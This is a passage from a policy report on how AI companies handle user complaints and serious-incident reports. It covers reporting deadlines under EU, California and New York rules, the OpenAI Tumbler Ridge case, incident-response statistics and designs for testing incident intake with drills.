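Complaints can still lead to better evidence. In September 2024 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2024), formally contacted a range of platforms, partly because people had told its contact centre about their difficulties. It was concerned that users struggled to find the reporting forms and might not get a timely or satisfactory response.

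A standing reporting system could collect these experiences more reliably. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people report problems with a particular AI system to an organisation that looks for patterns and acts on them. The AI company, a business customer or an independent body could run the reporting system. The company would have the most information and could fix problems directly, but it could ignore the findings. An independent body would have less information but could put pressure on the company.

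Dai and colleagues compare two American databases, one of reported side effects after vaccination and one of complaints about banks. Health agencies monitor the vaccine reports and investigate when a side effect occurs unusually often with a particular vaccine. Later analysis of these reports helped to show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men. The consumer finance agency passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from patterns in those complaints.

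The proposal concerns how AI systems behave, but a charity could use the same approach to study how companies handle reports. It could ask people who report abuse to record the date, the form they used and any reply. If 300 people had no reply from OpenAI after a month, the charity would have evidence of a problem across many languages and kinds of abuse, without having to invent any reports. It would still not know how many other people had received a reply, or what OpenAI had done about the 300 reports.

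### Telling a silent company from an idle one

To find out whether a company acts silently or does nothing, an investigator needs covert reports, control of the reported accounts, similar accounts that nobody reports, and the company's own records. For reports of clear violations that received no reply, the results could look like this:

| Company's records | Reported accounts, compared with unreported ones | Likely explanation |
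|---|---|---|
| Someone reviewed the report and imposed a penalty | More warnings or suspensions | Silent action |
| Someone reviewed and rejected the report | No difference | A silent decision, possibly a wrong one |
| The report is there, but nobody opened it | No difference | The company is idle |
| The report is missing | No difference | A filter discarded it, or staff never recorded it |

An authority can demand these records. It should ask for every report the company received in the same weeks, so that staff cannot pick out the test reports and tidy up the files on them. A private group would need the company to cooperate, as one developer did when it gave the Government Accountability Office its own analysis of the 2026 test.

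Without the records, a private group can still detect when a company acts on reports without answering them. If the company suspends 12 of 20 reported accounts and one of 20 unreported ones, it is clearly acting on reports. If it suspends one account in each set, the group cannot tell whether reviewers rejected the reports or never saw them.

The tester can also put her screenshot on a web page she controls, link to it in the report, and check whether anyone opens it. A visit is weak evidence of a review, because a security program may have followed the link automatically. If nobody visits, that is even weaker evidence that the report went unreviewed, since a careful reviewer may refuse to open a stranger's link.

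## Testing the intake of serious incidents

An invented report of a death or an attack on a power grid could do a great deal of harm if a company believes it, whereas an invented complaint about an impersonating character would do little. Staff might call the police, shut down a service that thousands of people are using, or file a legal notice with a regulator.

Reports of serious incidents are also rare, so a tester can't hide a test report in a busy queue or send 30 to calculate a rate. The people who report these incidents are often business customers, researchers or the company's own staff. They tend to use an account manager, a security programme or an internal hotline, and a company can run its public form well while neglecting all three.

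### Duties and deadlines in December 2026

| Rule | Deadline for telling an authority | Clock starts when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | Applies, but probably to no systems yet |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Applies to companies that signed |
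| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or the risk | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU postponed parts of the act in July, but the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 73 among them. However, the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. According to *Article 113*, those rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other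 EU safety laws cover. A company could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report under Article 73 until the rules covering its systems start.

The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. Once the duty takes effect, many serious incident reports will go to the Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office will receive them as part of its role in supervising products such as ChatGPT.

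The code of practice matters more for now. It is voluntary, but it shows developers of the most capable models how to meet their binding duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused to. Signatories promise to help customers, users and other outsiders report incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channel. A tester can check whether they do this by looking for the channel on the pages a business customer would read, without sending anything.

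California's law covers a narrow set of "critical safety incidents". These are deaths or injuries that result from stolen or altered model weights or from a loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

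SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel for the public to report such incidents. People who use it don't have to go through the company, and the office can compare their reports with whatever the developer files. As with a child-protection hotline, a tester should never send it an invented case.

Employees get stronger guarantees than the public. Large developers must let them report serious dangers anonymously within the company, and must send whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Unlike Doe, an employee can therefore see whether the company is meeting its obligations.

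For most incidents, New York has the shortest deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she described the limit as 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

### How a slow inbox delays the deadline

Under all these rules, the reporting deadline depends on what somebody knows. Suppose a hospital emails a developer's support address on 1 March about a patient's death, and the support desk passes the email to the legal team on 10 March. If the company counts its ten days from 10 March, the authority may not hear about the death until 20 March.

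A regulator could reply that the company knew on 1 March, since its employee could read the email. Article 73 does not define awareness, so either side might win. The words "where applicable, the deployer" could also mean that the reporting period starts when the hospital learns of the incident, even if the email is still in the developer's queue.

New York's wording seems to leave the most room for delay. A company that takes three weeks to decide whether an event was an incident could still report within 72 hours of deciding. A test of incident intake should therefore record when the report arrived, when someone first understood it, and when the company formally called it an incident.

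### What happened at OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had earlier decided not to call the police about her, and most of what the public knows about that decision comes from the company and from the people suing it.

OpenAI confirms the outline of the case. According to O'Leary, OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police. Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

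*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The complaints filed in September say that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", meaning they do not claim to know it first-hand.

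Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that politics or public relations played a role. As Bond quotes him, he does not directly address whether investigators recommended a referral. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some employees had urged the company's leaders to notify the police, so this part of the allegation has support outside the lawsuits. Who rejected the idea, and why, remains disputed.

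The courts may settle some of this. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia instead of California. The province has sued in San Francisco for an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026). On 5 December, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the shooter's chats made public. The chats will let outsiders judge how clear the warning signs were, but only OpenAI's internal messages can show who made which decisions.

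### How the policy on calling the police changed

OpenAI's public wording about reporting threats to the police has become firmer. *Helping people when they need it most* said that if reviewers found an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer" the case to the police. *Our commitment to community safety* now says "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. But OpenAI still decides which risks are imminent and credible, so an outsider can't assess the promise from the text alone.

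Besides loosening its referral criteria, OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had begun this work with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked the company for the exact date.

The date matters because OpenAI says it would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria. If those criteria were in place before 10 February, as O'Leary's wording suggests, checking old bans against them could have led to a referral before anyone died. Canada's AI minister later asked for such a check. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Altman told him reassessments were already under way.

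None of the rules in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to contact the police in June 2025. SB 53 was not yet in force, and a planned school shooting would probably fall below its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, noted that OpenAI had not given its plan for carrying out its promises to the government, and argued for legal obligations instead of voluntary commitments. That argument is persuasive, but a legal duty to report would also need a threshold, and a low one would send the police to many people who were only venting or writing fiction.

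A mystery shopper could not have found this problem. OpenAI's own system flagged the account and people reviewed it, so the first five stages of the handling chain worked or did not apply. In such a case, the important questions are whether the reviewers' recommendation reached someone with the power to act and whether anyone recorded the reason for refusing it.

### How often companies respond in public

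Public responses to AI incidents are rare. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm or near harm involving AI. In their March 2025 copy, 48 of the 962 incidents (5 percent) had a report that the database's editors had tagged as a response. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, and the share among incidents added since then was 5.8 percent.

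Anything that directly acknowledged the incident counted as a response. Many incidents at large technology companies drew few or no formal responses, even when the same company had built and deployed the system and it was clear whom to ask. Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that harmed organisations got more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

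The 5 percent figure is weak evidence of how companies handle reports privately. A company can fix a fault and write to the victim without telling the press, and an editor can miss a statement. The database also depends on what journalists choose to cover. Even so, the apparent advantage for organisations is worth testing, because a small business customer may get slower treatment than a large one for the same incident.

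There is even less evidence on how AI vendors respond to researchers who report flaws. Longpre and colleagues compared the vendors' forms and policies, but not their replies.

### Three safer designs

A company can test its incident intake without exposing the public to a false alarm, and a regulator or auditor can ask for the results.

| Step | Unannounced drill | Marked test record | Review of past reports |
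|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get permission | A senior manager signs the plan | The head of incident response signs it | The company grants access to records |
| 2. Decide who knows | One trusted insider, the controller | Anyone who opens the record | Everyone |
| 3. Prepare the material | An invented incident from a cover customer | A record with a test code | Real reports from every channel |
| 4. Prevent outside effects | The controller intercepts calls and notices | Software blocks them | The reviewers only read |
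| 5. Measure | Speed and judgement | Lost or misdirected reports | Whether staff made sound decisions |
| 6. Finish | Tell the staff the same day | Remove the record from the statistics | Reopen any case that staff got wrong |

Computer security teams have long used unannounced drills. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes covert tests that senior managers approve but security staff do not know about. Some organisations appoint a trusted third party to make sure staff check whether an attack is real before responding. Unlike in a test run from outside the organisation, the employer has agreed to the deception and can tell staff in advance that drills happen.

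The controller needs real power to stop the test and any response it triggers. On 13 January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained "this is not a drill". An officer believed the threat was real and sent a missile alert to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. An investigation by the US Federal Communications Commission found that the software used the same confirmation wording for test and real alerts.

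An AI company should therefore not rely on a phrase in the message. During the drill, it can replace the authority's address in its notice template with the controller's, and route calls for the cover customer to a colleague. The controller also has to watch for effects other than a notice, because an engineer who thinks a model is causing harm may switch it off for every customer.

A tester can check an AI company's intake by sending marked test records through it, as companies already do with staff hotlines. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) suggests that prosecutors ask whether a company tests its hotline, "for example by tracking a report from start to finish". The tester could send one harmless record a month through each route, including the support address in a customer contract, the security programme and the staff hotline. Each record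 would carry a code that lets the company's software recognise it and block it from being sent outside the company.

This design can detect lost reports with little effort. If the record from the security programme never reaches the incident team, a real one might not either. But anyone who opens the record can see that it is a test, so it reveals little about how staff would judge a frightening message in the middle of the night. The tester should also check that the code does not route the record differently from real reports.

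**Reviews of past reports.** Only this design uses real incidents, and it needs deep access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors of leading AI companies see governance records and interview staff, and that a serious incident trigger a fresh review. Both the access and the fresh review would help an auditor find out who received a warning like the one about Van Rootselaar and what they did with it.

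A reviewer who relies only on the incident register would miss reports that staff never recorded, which is also the weakness of GAO's sample of recorded complaints. She should search support mailboxes, closed tickets and spam folders as well, for words such as "injured", "police" and "hospital". Hindsight can distort her judgment, because a message looks more alarming to someone who knows its author later killed people. To reduce this bias, a colleague can mix the known disasters with ordinary cases and remove the outcomes, so that two reviewers can rate each case on what staff could see at the time.

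The ordinary cases also show how many more users a stricter rule would refer to the police, which the attacker's chats alone cannot show. Suppose a company banned 4,000 accounts for violent content last year and referred 20 to the police. If new criteria would have referred 200, and one of the extra 180 users went on to attack someone, the company has to weigh that attack against police inquiries into the 179 who did not.

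### A drill on a Friday afternoon

The company, the customer and the times in this example are invented. The company has signed the EU code of practice and wants to know whether it could meet the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure.

The chief executive signs the plan and makes the deputy head of security the controller. The company's contract database lists a made-up water utility as a customer. On Friday 12 March 2027, a colleague playing the utility's operations manager writes to the support address in its contract. He says that an agent running on the company's model changed the settings at a treatment works, that pumps are damaged beyond repair, and that 40,000 homes have no water.

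| Time | Event | Since the report arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 16:40 | Report received; automatic receipt sent | 0 |
| Friday 18:25 | Support agent gives it severity 3 of 4, "customer outage" | 1 h 45 min |
| Saturday 09:10 | Weekend agent rereads it and changes it to severity 1 | 16 h 30 min |
| Saturday 10:20 | On-call incident manager answers her second page | 17 h 40 min |
| Saturday 11:50 | Head of safety, who can decide to notify, joins the call | 19 h 10 min |
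| Saturday 13:15 | She decides to notify the AI Office | 20 h 35 min |
| Saturday 15:30 | Lawyer sends the notice, which goes to the controller | 22 h 50 min |
| Saturday 15:35 | Controller ends the drill and tells everyone involved | 22 h 55 min |

The company sent the notice just over 25 hours before the deadline. Under a 24-hour limit, like California's for imminent danger, it would have had only 70 minutes to spare. The report did not have the right severity for the first 16 and a half hours, until 09:10 on Saturday, which was 72 percent of the time the company took to send the notice.

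The legal deadline depends on when the company became aware of the incident. It is Sunday at 16:40 if the company became aware when the email arrived, and Monday at 09:10 if it became aware when the ticket was given the correct severity. If the weekend agent had not reread the ticket and the support team had next looked at it on Monday at 09:00, the company would have missed the Sunday deadline without knowing about it.

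The support agent's mistake was understandable, because the severity menu described technical faults and had no entry for harm to people. The company could add two questions to the ticket, asking whether anyone is hurt and whether an essential service has stopped, and automatically page the incident manager if either answer is yes. It could then send a marked test record to check that the page goes out, and run another unannounced drill a few months later with a different customer and kind of harm.
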